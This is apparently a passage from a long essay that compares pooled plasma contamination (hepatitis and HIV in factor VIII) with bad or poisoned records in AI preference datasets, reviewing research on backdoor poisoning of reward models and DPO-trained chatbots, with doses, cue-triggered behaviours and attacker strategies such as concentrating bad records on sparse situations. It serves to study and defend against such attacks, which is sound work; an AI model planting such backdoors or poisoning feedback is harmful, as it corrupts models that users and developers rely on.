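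Suppose three annotators compare the same two answers, and each picks the worse one 5% of the time. The majority is wrong only when at least two annotators are. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or about 0.71%, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. The majority is therefore wrong about 0.7% of the time. With five annotators, that falls to about 0.1%.

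Voting helps much less with hard questions. If each annotator is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of three is still wrong 35% of the time. Voting increases errors when something misleads most people, such as a convincing but false legal citation. If each annotator is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and adding annotators raises the error rate further.

Pooling can dilute bad answers even without a vote on each pair, because the reward model learns from the overall proportion of choices. Suppose 70% of people prefer letter A to letter B, and 1% of annotators reverse their answers. The measured preference for A falls to 69.6% (0.99 × 70% + 0.01 × 30%), and the score gap that the reward model learns shrinks from 0.85 to 0.83. Half of the annotators would have to reverse their answers before A lost its lead.

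### How one bad unit reaches everyone

The argument for spread comes from medicine. In a journal forum on plasma pools that included contributions from Barker and Bove (1980), Kenneth Woods and Bernard Horowitz of the New York Blood Center used a simple formula for the risk:

P(at least one infectious donor) = 1 − (1 − r)^n

Here r is the chance that any one donor is infectious and n is the number of donors. The chance that no donor is infectious is (1 − r)^n, so the chance that at least one is infectious is 1 − (1 − r)^n. If one donor in 1,000 is infectious, the risk grows quickly with the size of the pool.

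| Donors in the pool | Chance of at least one infectious donor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Suppose 5,000 patients each receive plasma from a different donor. On average, five of them receive infectious plasma. If all 5,000 instead receive a product made from one pool of the same donors' plasma, there is a 99% chance that all of them are exposed, because each infectious donor's plasma now reaches 5,000 patients instead of one.

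Pool size matters less to patients who need treatment for life. Someone who receives plasma from 1,000 donors one at a time also has a 63% chance of receiving some from an infectious donor. As Barker pointed out, small pools therefore mainly protect people who need treatment once or twice. Chatbot users are more like the lifelong patients, because even a single answer comes from a model trained on the whole dataset.

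American advisers heard that a single infected donation could end up in as many as 50 plasma pools in a year, according to a chronology from Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry. If developers copy a preference dataset into other datasets, its bad records could spread just as widely.

If one in 1,000 annotators is a saboteur, a project with 10,000 contractors has about ten, and by the same formula it is almost certain to have at least one. But Woods and Horowitz assumed that one infectious unit makes the whole pool infectious. That was plausible for hepatitis B because, as Bove noted, some infected serum could still transmit the disease after being diluted 100,000 to 10 million times. A pool of 5,000 donors dilutes each donation only about 5,000 times. It is much less obvious that one bad record can spoil a whole dataset.

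### Share or count

The assumption doesn't hold for every infection either. Paul Brown, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, explained why at a 1997 congressional hearing (House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight, *FDA Oversight*, 1998). He was discussing Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a rare and fatal brain disease that had never been shown to spread between people through blood. If a donor's blood did carry it, he expected the donation to contain perhaps 10 to 40 infectious particles, which would go to about the same number of recipients in any pool of 10,000 donors or more. A donation containing HIV, by contrast, could saturate the entire pool.

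A congressman asked whether the ideal pool size was either one or infinity. Brown replied that extreme dilution would prevent infection only if two or three particles were needed together to cause it. If a single particle was enough, enlarging the pool would eventually stop reducing the number of people at risk.

Suppose 40 particles are distributed at random among 1,000 doses. On average, fewer than one dose will contain two or more particles. With 10,000 doses, that average falls below 0.1. The larger pool therefore almost eliminates infection if it takes two particles to infect someone, but if one is enough, about 40 people are at risk with either pool.

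Some damage to AI models shrinks as honest data grows. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares of the text used to train language models, then measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law: it was proportional to the bad share raised to some exponent. They prove that when a model's errors respond smoothly to the bad data, the exponent is normally 2, so halving the bad share cuts the damage to a quarter. In their training runs, the exponent was not a whole number and varied with the model's size and the length of training. The experiments tested general quality on ordinary text, not preference comparisons, but they support the view that honest data dilutes faults scattered through a dataset.

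Adding clean data does little to dilute a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that an attack needed a similar number of bad examples whether the clean dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. This is probably because hardly any honest records contain the attacker's trigger phrase, so few can offset the bad ones.

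Adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) began with sets of bad examples that had little or no effect by themselves. When they added clean examples of the same kind of task, without the cue, the model learned to misbehave when the cue appeared.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. The task and the cue always appear together in the bad examples, so those examples don't establish which one goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which makes the cue the better predictor of it. Clean data on unrelated tasks generally weakened the effect, and the attack still needed a minimum number of bad examples. The researchers used small models and built the bad data themselves, so how often this happens in practice remains unknown. Still, the experiments show that a developer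 can't clear a suspicious batch just by training a model on it alone and finding nothing wrong.

### Annotators who make the same mistake

If three annotators each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. If all three copy their answers from the same chatbot, and it is wrong 5% of the time, the majority is also wrong 5% of the time. The same happens if only two of them copy the chatbot, because they always outvote the third.

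Now suppose that a third of all annotators copy the chatbot and the developer assigns three annotators to each item at random. About 26% of items will have at least two annotators who copy, and the majority's overall error rate will rise to about 1.8%. Collecting many more judgements per item would fix this, because the honest two-thirds would outvote the rest. But if more than about 47% of annotators copy, their votes and the others' ordinary mistakes will usually form a majority when the chatbot is wrong. Adding annotators then brings the error rate close to the chatbot's 5%.

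Annotators can lose their independence without cheating. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers assigned themes to quotations from community conversations, with five people working on each quotation. In the main experiment, when workers had no help, the majority on each quotation chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on screen.

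The workers who saw suggestions spent at least as long on each quotation as those who didn't, and they were not significantly more likely to fail questions that checked their understanding, so gold questions would probably not have singled them out. Their greater agreement also made the labels look more reliable, although the task was subjective and Schroeder and colleagues couldn't say that the chatbot's labels were better.

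A standard formula estimates how much evidence is left when people or models tend to make the same mistakes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

In the formula, k is the number of voters and c is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Kohli applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

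Agreement between the models was much weaker evidence than it seemed. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Giving the more accurate models more weight barely helped. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes on these tasks, so people share errors too, but less than the models do.

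If annotators consulted different chatbots, their judgements would regain only some of the lost independence. Kim, Garg and colleagues report in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Matching judgements from three annotators who secretly use chatbots may give a developer little more evidence than a single judgement.

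### Situations with few honest records

A bad share of 0.5% is an average over the whole dataset, so the share can be higher in some kinds of situation. Suppose a pool contains 100,000 comparisons covering 5,000 kinds of situation, or about 20 comparisons for each. If 500 of the comparisons are bad and fall at random, about 90% of the situations have no bad comparisons, and good comparisons outnumber bad ones in almost every situation. Halder and colleagues use a similar idea in their theoretical model, which counts the good and bad examples separately for each thing the trained model has to learn.

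An attacker can concentrate the bad records on one situation. If only 20 honest records cover that situation, the 500 bad records make up 96% of the evidence about it, even though they are only 0.5% of the pool.

Adding more data of the usual mix helps very slowly. Doubling the pool lowers the bad share to 0.25% overall, but only to 93% in the targeted situation. The pool would have to grow to about 2.5 million records before honest records in that situation were as numerous as bad ones. The developer could instead collect 480 more honest comparisons about that situation alone, but would first have to know which situation the attacker had chosen.

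Training in one situation can affect a model's behavior in another. A model trained on thousands of comparisons in which annotators rejected invented statutes may also learn to reject them in an unfamiliar area of law. The 96% figure therefore measures the evidence that directly concerns the situation, not the probability that the model will misbehave.

One annotator can exploit the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under one existing method of combining preferences, a single dishonest annotator can in the worst case make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. The annotator does this by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone else.

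Averaging can let one dishonest annotator change the pooled result. Suppose 99 annotators don't care whether an answer mentions a particular company, so each gives this feature a weight of 0. The hundredth pretends to care and gives it a weight of 50. The average is then 0.5, which could be more than the average weight on politeness, because no honest annotator gave the feature a negative weight to offset the 50. The median, or middle value, is still 0.

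Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and then taking a median. This requires the developer to know who made each comparison and each annotator to judge a wide enough range of answers. They also prove that ruling out manipulation completely can make the model worse. Under any method that leaves no annotator able to gain by lying, the model may, in the worst case, satisfy a group of k annotators only 1/k as well as the best possible model would. Their proofs concern simplified settings and worst cases, so most dishonest annotators would probably do far less damage.

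### Where the comparison with infection fails

A virus multiplies inside the patient, so a tiny dose can cause a full infection, but a bad feedback record can't copy itself. It acts only through training, where each comparison changes the reward model's scores by a limited amount. Honest comparisons of similar answers push the scores back, whereas adding healthy plasma mostly just dilutes a virus.

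Exposure also means something different for chatbot users than for plasma recipients. Everyone who uses a chatbot uses a model trained on the whole pool, so the plasma formula counts them all as exposed to any bad record in it, but most will not be harmed. A bad comparison about tenancy law is unlikely to affect a recipe, and few users will ever type the cue that triggers a backdoor. A developer can use the formula to show that a large dataset almost certainly contains some bad records, but not to estimate how many users those records will harm.

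Bad inputs come closest to multiplying when developers train one model on another's answers, because a fault in the first model can pass to the second without an annotator adding another bad record. Clarke and colleagues warn that the risk may be hard to detect when a developer trains a model on the combined output of several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unwanted trait, the new model might show it only in that model's subject, and a safety test that leaves out the subject would miss it.

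## Pooled plasma and the spread of hepatitis

Factor VIII is a protein that helps blood clot, and people with the most common form of haemophilia have too little of it. Manufacturers extracted it from the pooled plasma of many donors and dried it into a powder called factor VIII concentrate, which patients could keep at home and inject.

Some manufacturers bought plasma and others relied on volunteers, and pools ranged from about a hundred donations to tens of thousands. Comparing the infections that followed therefore tests how much clean donors or small pools protect the people who use a pooled product.

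### How the pools grew

British doctors had learned to distrust large pools of plasma by the 1940s. The Infected Blood Inquiry quotes 1949 figures from Lehane and colleagues showing that jaundice developed in 0.8% of patients transfused with whole blood, 1.3% of those given plasma from pools of up to ten donors, and 11.9% of those given plasma from pools of at least 300. By 1951 Britain had stopped using large pools for transfusion.

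Large pools returned with factor VIII. The average pool at Oxford contained 192 donations in 1971, and by March 1985 British concentrate was labelled as coming from pools of up to 10,000. Larger pools were more efficient to process, and Britain wanted to make enough concentrate to stop importing it from the United States. Those imports were dangerous partly because their pools could contain 10,000 to 30,000 donations.

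Pooling did make doses more predictable. One donor's plasma may contain half the usual amount of factor VIII and another's one and a half times the usual amount, so a doctor using a single donation can't be sure of the dose. Combining about ten donations evens this out. But one infected donation can contaminate the whole pool, so enlarging it to thousands adds a great deal of risk for very little extra precision.

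Rosemary Biggs, who directed the haemophilia centre at Oxford, thought dilution might also help against infection. She accepted that a pool was more likely than a single donation to contain hepatitis, but suggested that the diluted virus might be less dangerous to a patient than one infected bottle. In her data, from pools averaging about 190 donations, patients with severe haemophilia did not get significantly more hepatitis as they used more concentrate. British producers then moved to pools more than six times as large, which her results could not justify.

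Biggs noted an exception for mildly affected patients, who had received little treatment before and did get a lot of hepatitis from large-pool products. This exception deserved more attention than the general finding, because severely affected patients had already received so much blood that many were probably infected or immune, leaving few for a contaminated batch to infect.

### Concentrate from unpaid donors

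To find out how dangerous a batch was, researchers needed patients who had never received concentrate. They also had to test the patients' blood repeatedly, because many infected people felt well.

*Non-A non-B hepatitis after transfusion of factor VIII in infrequently treated patients* (1983), by Fletcher, Trowell and colleagues at Oxford, reported that all nine patients who received factor VIII concentrate for the first time developed non-A non-B hepatitis. Doctors diagnosed this disease by ruling out the A and B viruses, and researchers later traced it to the hepatitis C virus. The study's table of patients shows that seven of the nine received concentrate from unpaid British donors and two received an American commercial product, although its discussion says that all nine received the British product. Among patients who had used factor VIII before, five of the 12 who received only the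 British product developed hepatitis, which is consistent with earlier treatment having left some of them immune.

The British pools contained between 1,413 and 2,504 donations. Fletcher and colleagues suggested that the pools might have grown so large that using volunteers no longer brought any benefit.

In *High risk of non-A non-B hepatitis after a first exposure*, Kernoff, Lee and colleagues (1985) report similar results from a London hospital. The disease developed in all nine patients who received American commercial factor VIII for the first time and in ten of the 12 who received the British product. The two who did not develop it had previously received more British blood products than the other ten. Volunteers' plasma may still have made the disease milder, since 30% of the patients on the British product had symptoms, compared with about two-thirds of those on the commercial one.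 But some of the patients on the British product were infants, in whom mild symptoms are hard to notice.

Together, the two studies found hepatitis in 17 of 19 first-time patients on British factor VIII and in all 11 on the American product, a difference that chance could easily produce. The gap was much wider for unpooled blood products, for which Kernoff and colleagues put the American rate of this hepatitis at about 28% with paid donors and 7% with volunteers.

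The pooling formula explains why the gap nearly vanished. Kernoff and colleagues cite a British study in which 2.4% of patients developed this hepatitis after receiving about seven units of blood products each. This implies that roughly one donation in 300 was infectious. The table applies that rate to British pool sizes and adds a hypothetical virus carried by one donation in 100,000.

| Year | Donations per pool | Chance of contamination, common virus | Chance of contamination, rare virus |
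|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 192 | 47% | 0.2% |
| 1975 | 830 | 94% | 0.8% |
| 1977 | 2,000 | 99.9% | 2% |
| 1980 | up to 5,000 | nearly 100% | 5% |
| 1985 | up to 10,000 | nearly 100% | 10% |

(The pool sizes come from the Inquiry. The last two are maximums, and actual pools were often smaller.)

Hepatitis was common enough among donors that most of the extra risk from pooling was already present by 1975. Richard Lane, who ran the main British laboratory, argued in 1980 that a pool of more than 100 to 200 kg of plasma (roughly 500 to 1,000 donations) had none of the protection of a small one. He was about right for hepatitis, but the risk from a rare virus keeps rising almost in proportion to the size of the pool, and HIV was about to reach British donors.

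Careful donor selection also matters more when the virus is rare. If it made infectious donations ten times rarer, a pool of 10,000 would still almost certainly contain the common virus, but its chance of containing the rare one would fall from 10% to 1%. Similarly, replacing paid annotators with volunteers could achieve little in a large dataset if a few bad records were enough to do the damage, but it would help much more if the damage depended on the proportion of bad records.

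### HIV in volunteers' plasma

In late 1984, Scottish doctors found that patients in Edinburgh had caught HIV from a batch of concentrate made in Scotland. About 4,000 unpaid donors had contributed to it, according to the Infected Blood Inquiry. The patients' consultant, Christopher Ludlam, at first reacted with stunned disbelief. The Inquiry thinks that some British doctors trusted unpaid donation so completely that they could not believe it would ever transmit serious infection.

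The Irish Haemophilia Society's *Tribunal News 37* (2015) summarises evidence that 170 of the 1,100 people with haemophilia in the Netherlands caught HIV between 1981 and 1985, half from commercial products and half from domestic ones. The figures leave out how many people used each type of product, so we can't conclude from them that the two were equally risky.

Payment made the spread of HIV worse in one respect, because paid donors gave plasma so often. Michael Rodell, a vice-president of the American manufacturer Armour, told a US advisory committee in 1983 that four infected people, giving at the usual rate for paid donors, could contaminate the world's supply of factor VIII. An annotator who works full time across several projects could likewise add records to many more datasets than an occasional volunteer could.

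### What small pools could do

Some patients received cryoprecipitate, a less concentrated source of factor VIII that blood services made from single donations. None of the five patients who received it in Kernoff and colleagues' study developed hepatitis, but together they had been exposed to only 186 donations. If one donation in 300 was infectious, there was a better than even chance that all five would escape infection, so the small number of donations is enough to explain the result.

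The most direct comparison of small and large pools of concentrate comes from Sweden. In *Acute Hepatitis Non-A, Non-B following Administration of Factor VIII Concentrates*, Norkrans, Widell and colleagues (1981) looked back at patients who had used two brands. One was made from the pooled plasma of 100 to 250 Scandinavian volunteers, and the other from that of up to 2,000 donors, some of them paid. After a first treatment, hepatitis developed in 1 of 13 patients on the small-pool brand and 4 of 10 on the large-pool brand.

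If the two brands had been equally dangerous, a gap at least this large in favour of the small pools would appear by chance about one time in eleven. Even if the difference is real, the study can't show whether it came from the size of the pools or from the donors.

Norkrans and colleagues also counted only people who had become ill. In the London study, 43% of patients who received concentrate had symptoms, although nearly all were infected. At that rate, four ill patients in ten is about what we would expect if the large-pool brand infected everyone, while one in 13 suggests two or three infections from the small-pool brand. The small-pool brand was probably safer, but not as safe as a rate of one in 13 implies.

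The British figures from 1949 are better evidence for small pools, because they show a ninefold difference in jaundice. But they concern plasma for transfusion, and small pools protect transfusion patients better than they protect people with severe haemophilia, who need treatment for life.

A laboratory at Oxford made a few batches from a small, highly selected group of donors, and these still transmitted some hepatitis. James Smith, a scientist there, recalled that the pattern was consistent with one or two of the donors being infectious.

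### Destroying viruses after pooling

Manufacturers could also treat the plasma after pooling it, but it was hard to destroy viruses without destroying factor VIII, a fragile protein. In 1975 Scottish scientists lost a noticeable amount of it by raising the temperature of one step from 20°C to 30°C.

The German company Behringwerke solved this by adding sugar and an amino acid, which protected the protein while it was heated in solution at 60°C for ten hours. In a trial published in 1987, doctors gave the concentrate, made in batches from about 10,000 paid and mostly American donors, to 26 patients who had never received a blood product. None developed hepatitis during a year of follow-up. With only 26 patients, the true risk could have been as high as 11%, but untreated concentrate infected nearly everyone. Heating destroyed 30% to 40% of the factor VIII, so the company needed more plasma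 for each dose.

Other ways of heating worked less well. In *Reduced risk of non-A, non-B hepatitis after a first exposure*, Kernoff, Miller and colleagues (1987) tested an American product heated in a solvent, and five of 18 patients developed hepatitis. One of the 18 used the product for 11 months without becoming infected, then switched to another company's concentrate, which had been heated as a dry powder. He developed hepatitis within four weeks, so immunity can't have been what protected him earlier.

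Four of the five infections came from a single batch, which infected everyone who received it. The manufacturer later learned that this batch contained plasma that a supplier had diverted after it failed a German screening test for signs of liver disease. Kernoff and colleagues think the pool may have contained too much virus for the treatment to destroy. A treatment that removes a fixed proportion of the virus leaves more behind when there is more to begin with, so manufacturers still needed to choose donors carefully. Something similar could happen in annotation if an agency sold one developer the comparisons that another had rejected.

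Treatment had one great advantage over testing donors, because it could work against a pathogen that nobody had identified. *The AIDS epidemic in haemophilia patients II* (2012) recounts that four American manufacturers obtained licences for products heated to reduce hepatitis in 1983 and early 1984, before scientists had established that HIV causes AIDS. Most of the early products did little to prevent hepatitis, but heating proved much more effective against HIV.

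Manufacturers didn't always understand why a treatment worked. The main English laboratory heated its dry concentrate at 80°C for 72 hours and found that patients no longer caught hepatitis. Its scientists thought the product survived such heat because it was unusually pure. Scottish scientists therefore made a purer one, but it broke down when heated. They eventually discovered that survival depended on the method of freeze-drying, and their hepatitis-free product arrived about 18 months after the English one.

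### Armour's tests

Armour heated its dry concentrate at 60°C for 30 hours. In December 1984 it hired the virologist Alfred Prince to add a known quantity of HIV to the product and measure how much survived. The company hoped to show a reduction of more than 100,000-fold. Prince's stock of virus was weaker than expected, so he could show only that heating and freeze-drying together had reduced the virus by at least 300- to 1,000-fold.

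That first result was inconclusive, because no test can show the destruction of more virus than it started with. Prince's further experiments in 1985 were more worrying, because some virus survived even 72 hours at 60°C. US government scientists had obtained much better results with other companies' products, and Prince could not explain the difference. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry, Armour refused to let him publish, so he repeated the work independently and published it in May 1986.

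Armour meanwhile relied on other people's experiments. In *Memo from R B Christie to Plasma Team*, Christie (1986), the company's director of clinical services, cited tests in which dry heating at 60°C destroyed 90% of the virus in 32 minutes. At that rate, a 100,000-fold reduction takes less than three hours. But 30 hours at the same rate would give a 10⁵⁶-fold reduction, which no laboratory could check. Christie acknowledged that the process in those tests was not identical to Armour's.

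By then at least one British patient had apparently caught HIV from the heated product. He tested negative in January 1985, received two bottles in February and tested positive in May. He had no other known risk. Armour heard of the case that July but did not report it to the British health department until February 1986. It withdrew the product from Britain that October, after a doctor reported that two children had become infected.

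The Inquiry argues that Armour should have disclosed Prince's findings together with the results that contradicted them. A Canadian judge held in 2007 that it would have been unreasonable to release "confusing, incomplete and inconclusive information". The Inquiry's position is more convincing, because doctors could have switched to other heated products while scientists investigated the conflicting results.

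An AI developer can test a data-cleaning method much as Prince tested Armour's heating. It can add known bad records to a copy of its dataset, clean the copy exactly as it plans to clean the original, and count the planted records that remain. The size of the test limits what the developer can learn, as it did for Prince. If the method removes all of 300 planted records, it might still miss up to about 1% of similar ones, and it might miss far more of a kind nobody thought to plant.

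### Plasma from paid donors today

Manufacturers still make medicines from pooled plasma, much of it from paid donors. Companies usually pay plasma donors in the United States, which collected about 50 million litres for manufacturing in 2023, roughly 70% of the world's supply for these medicines, according to the US Food and Drug Administration.

These companies no longer rely on donors' honesty alone. The FDA requires them to test this plasma for HIV and hepatitis C with both antibody tests and the more sensitive genetic tests.

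Manufacturers then treat the pooled plasma to inactivate viruses. *Fractionation in a nutshell*, a set of course slides by Curling (2026), lists at least two inactivation steps that work in different ways and together reduce viruses by more than ten billion-fold to more than a trillion-fold. The steps need to differ because a virus may survive one of them. Solvent and detergent, for example, destroy viruses with a fatty coat, such as HIV and hepatitis C, but not those without one. Curling quotes a 2023 assessment by Farrugia that the current generation of plasma products has not transmitted infections.

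Pool size now matters much less than treatment to remove or inactivate viruses. *Blood Plasma Safety* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that limiting the number of donors lowers the risk somewhat, while treatment makes it extremely low. The risk was that low only if manufacturers followed the required procedures, and FDA inspectors had recently found many cases in which they had not.

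## How much bad feedback it takes to change a model

Researchers can measure how much bad feedback it takes to change a model by adding a known number of bad records to a dataset, training a model on it, and comparing that model with one trained on clean data. Most of these experiments try to plant a backdoor, a behavior triggered by a specific cue, because researchers can then test the same model with and without the cue. Researchers simulate the bad records in published datasets, so no real annotators take part.

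### From a damaged reward model to a damaged chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, used about 42,500 comparisons in which Anthropic's annotators had marked the less harmful of two answers. They corrupted some of these comparisons so that harmful answers would count as better whenever a cue appeared in the prompt. They then trained reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The table shows how often the smaller model's choice matched the original annotators'.

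| Bad share | Bad comparisons | Agreement without the cue | Agreement with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Guessing would give 50% agreement, so 212 bad comparisons were enough to make the reward model usually favour the harmful answer when the cue was present. The larger reward model did about as badly, with agreement falling from 76% to 45% after the same number of bad comparisons. Without the cue, agreement stayed within two percentage points of its original level for both models, so a developer who tested them on ordinary prompts would probably have missed the problem.

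Corrupting the finished chatbots took much more bad data. When Rando and Tramèr used the corrupted reward models to train chatbots of 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the backdoor appeared only once about 5% of the comparisons were bad, ten times the share that had corrupted the reward model. The backdoor was stronger at 10%. A 3% share could be enough if the attack covered only one harmful topic, which fits the earlier point that an attacker gains by concentrating on a situation with few honest records.

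The gap probably arises because annotators take no part in the last stage of RLHF. The chatbot then learns only from the reward model's scores of its own answers, and if it usually refuses harmful requests, the reward model has few harmful answers to score highly. Rando and Tramèr add that more bad records help the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its error and by showing the chatbot the cue more often. They also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest annotators disagree so much.

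The experiment assumed that the developer uses the same prompts to train the reward model and the chatbot. If the developer used new prompts for the chatbot, the cue would never appear in the last stage of training, and the chatbot would have little chance to learn how to respond to it.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the last stage can also strengthen a fault. They tried to make a model speak well or badly of a chosen company, organisation or group without any cue. They added 3,500 bad comparisons to 349,000 from Reddit (1%), or 2,000 to 44,000 from another Anthropic dataset (4.6%). In 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset and on whether the answers were favourable, a reward model of about 3 billion parameters then scored the attacker's answers above the ones people had originally preferred. They next trained an 11-billion-parameter model on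 its own highest-scoring answers. In most trials, one round was enough to double how often it produced what the attacker wanted, and further rounds generally increased the frequency again.

The different aims may explain the different results. A chatbot will readily praise a soft drink, so the reward model soon has examples to reward, but a chatbot trained to be harmless rarely writes instructions for a crime. Baumgärtner and colleagues' attacker could also write the answers in the bad records, while Rando and Tramèr's could only choose between answers a model had written, as many annotators do. Faults that look like ordinary helpful answers may therefore take less bad feedback to introduce than faults that conflict with a model's safety training.

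### Training directly on the comparisons

DPO trains the chatbot directly on the feedback records, without a reward model in between. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, 2025) used it to train three models of about 7 billion parameters on the same Anthropic comparisons. They report that corrupting 0.5% of the records, about 212, was enough to make a model harmful when the cue was present.

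That figure applies only to an attacker who has already trained a model on the clean data and used it to decide which records to corrupt. An attacker who picked records at random had to corrupt 4% to 5% of them to affect DPO, about the same as for RLHF. The two methods seem to differ mainly in how much an attacker gains by choosing the records carefully. Doing so made little difference to Rando and Tramèr's reward models, but it cut the share needed for DPO by a factor of eight or more.

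Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages protect it. DPO trains the chatbot directly on every comparison, so an unusually influential record keeps its influence. In RLHF, that record affects the chatbot only through the reward model and then through answers the chatbot itself writes, which probably makes records differ less in their influence.

Even for an informed attacker, the 0.5% result depends on the details of training. For Llama 2, one of the three models, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of answers to prompts with the cue on a scale from 1 to 5. After two passes through the data, the average was 2.09 with 0.5% of carefully chosen bad records and 1.99 with 0.5% of random ones. After five passes, it was 3.42 with the chosen 0.5% and 3.43 with 4% of random records. On a second measure, based on a reward model trained on clean data, the chosen 0.5% ranked somewhat below the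 random 4% even after five passes. Models also became more harmful when the researchers loosened the setting that keeps a DPO-trained model close to its starting point.

### How the effect grows with the dose

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, mainly with DPO. In one set of trials, the attacker corrupted 3% of the comparisons to make models mention a particular company, politician or political issue when a cue was present. Averaged over four such targets, the frequency of mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable.

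Model size doesn't explain this range. In one family of models, the average effect rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 points at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In another family, the larger of two models was more resistant. The target also mattered, since the same dose made Llama 2 mention a politician in 96% more of its answers and a carmaker in only 4% more. Changing only the wording of the cue moved another model's result from 5 points to 97. The share of bad records is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless everything else stays the same.

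Fu and colleagues also varied the share from 0.01% to 5% in three models and fitted an equation to each set of results. For a small model called Phi-2 and the name of the carmaker, the equation is:

ln f = 93.94r − 7.22

Here f is the fraction of answers that mention the carmaker, r is the fraction of comparisons that are bad, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because the logarithm applies to f, f grows exponentially with r. By this equation, the model mentions the carmaker in 0.07% of answers when no comparisons are bad, 0.19% when 1% are bad, 1.2% when 3% are bad and 8% when 5% are bad.

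Fu and colleagues' six equations seem to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of bad data can change a model substantially. In all six, 0.1% bad data raises the number of mentions by only 6% to 20% of a very low starting level, and most of the increase comes above 1%. Rando and Tramèr's chatbots showed a similar pattern, with little effect up to 4% and a clear effect at 5%.

The equations can't hold at every dose, because no name can appear in more than 100% of answers. For Llama 3 and the politician, the equation predicts 189% at a dose of 3%, but the measured increase was 86 points, so the effect must already have been levelling off.

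In further trials in which 5% of the comparisons were bad, models gave worse answers when the cue was present. Their helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, from about 63 in the two models for which Fu and colleagues give comparable figures. Honesty scores fell by no more than 12 points. The damage also spread to cues that appeared in none of the bad records. When the cues were dates, the two models also became less helpful for later dates, so a developer who found every cue in the data might still not know every prompt that triggers the fault.

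### Minimum doses in theory

An experiment tests only one attack, so a cleverer attacker might need fewer records. Mathematical proofs can in principle rule that out, but so far they only cover much simpler models, which choose answers by adding up fixed features of the text.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds comparisons to an honest dataset in order to teach a model some chosen behaviour. In the simplest version of RLHF, they prove that this many bad comparisons are enough:

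(λw² + 2wn) / 0.278

In this formula, n is the number of honest comparisons, w is the size of the reward model weights that would produce the behaviour, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps those weights small. For large datasets, the result grows in proportion to n. With 10,000 honest comparisons and both w and λ set to 1, the formula gives about 72,000 bad comparisons.

The formula gives a number of bad records that is always enough, but the attacker may need far fewer. A few hundred might be enough. A later paper nonetheless cites the result as showing that an attacker needs numerous bad records. For DPO, Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum, but its formula subtracts the number of honest comparisons. With a large honest dataset, the minimum is therefore negative and doesn't show how many bad records an attacker needs.

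They also prove that DPO becomes harder to corrupt than RLHF as the attacker's target moves further from the model's starting behaviour, but the experiments with informed attackers suggest the reverse. These results are compatible because the proof relies on the same minimum, and so has little bearing on large datasets, and because the experiments corrupted existing records, while the theory assumes the attacker adds new ones.

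*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a minimum number of changes for an attacker who can only reverse choices in a dataset the developer has already collected. In the paper's simplified version of DPO, each reversed choice pushes the model by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The push is at most 2β, where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If the honest data pulls the model away from the attacker's target with a force g, the attacker has to reverse at least g/(2β) choices. With β at 0.1 and g at 100, the minimum is 500.

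The force g is the sum of the pulls from every comparison in the clean dataset, so doubling the dataset with similar data roughly doubles both g and the number of choices the attacker must reverse. In this setting, the attacker therefore needs a certain share of the records rather than a fixed number. The attacker also has to find choices whose pushes combine in the right direction. Such choices may not exist, and determining whether they do is computationally hard in general.

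Annotators who only judge prompts and answers written by others are in much the same position as Yang and colleagues' attacker. An annotator who also writes the prompts has a great advantage, because they can include a cue in those prompts so that the honest data counteracts little of their bad feedback.

### Whether a fixed number is enough

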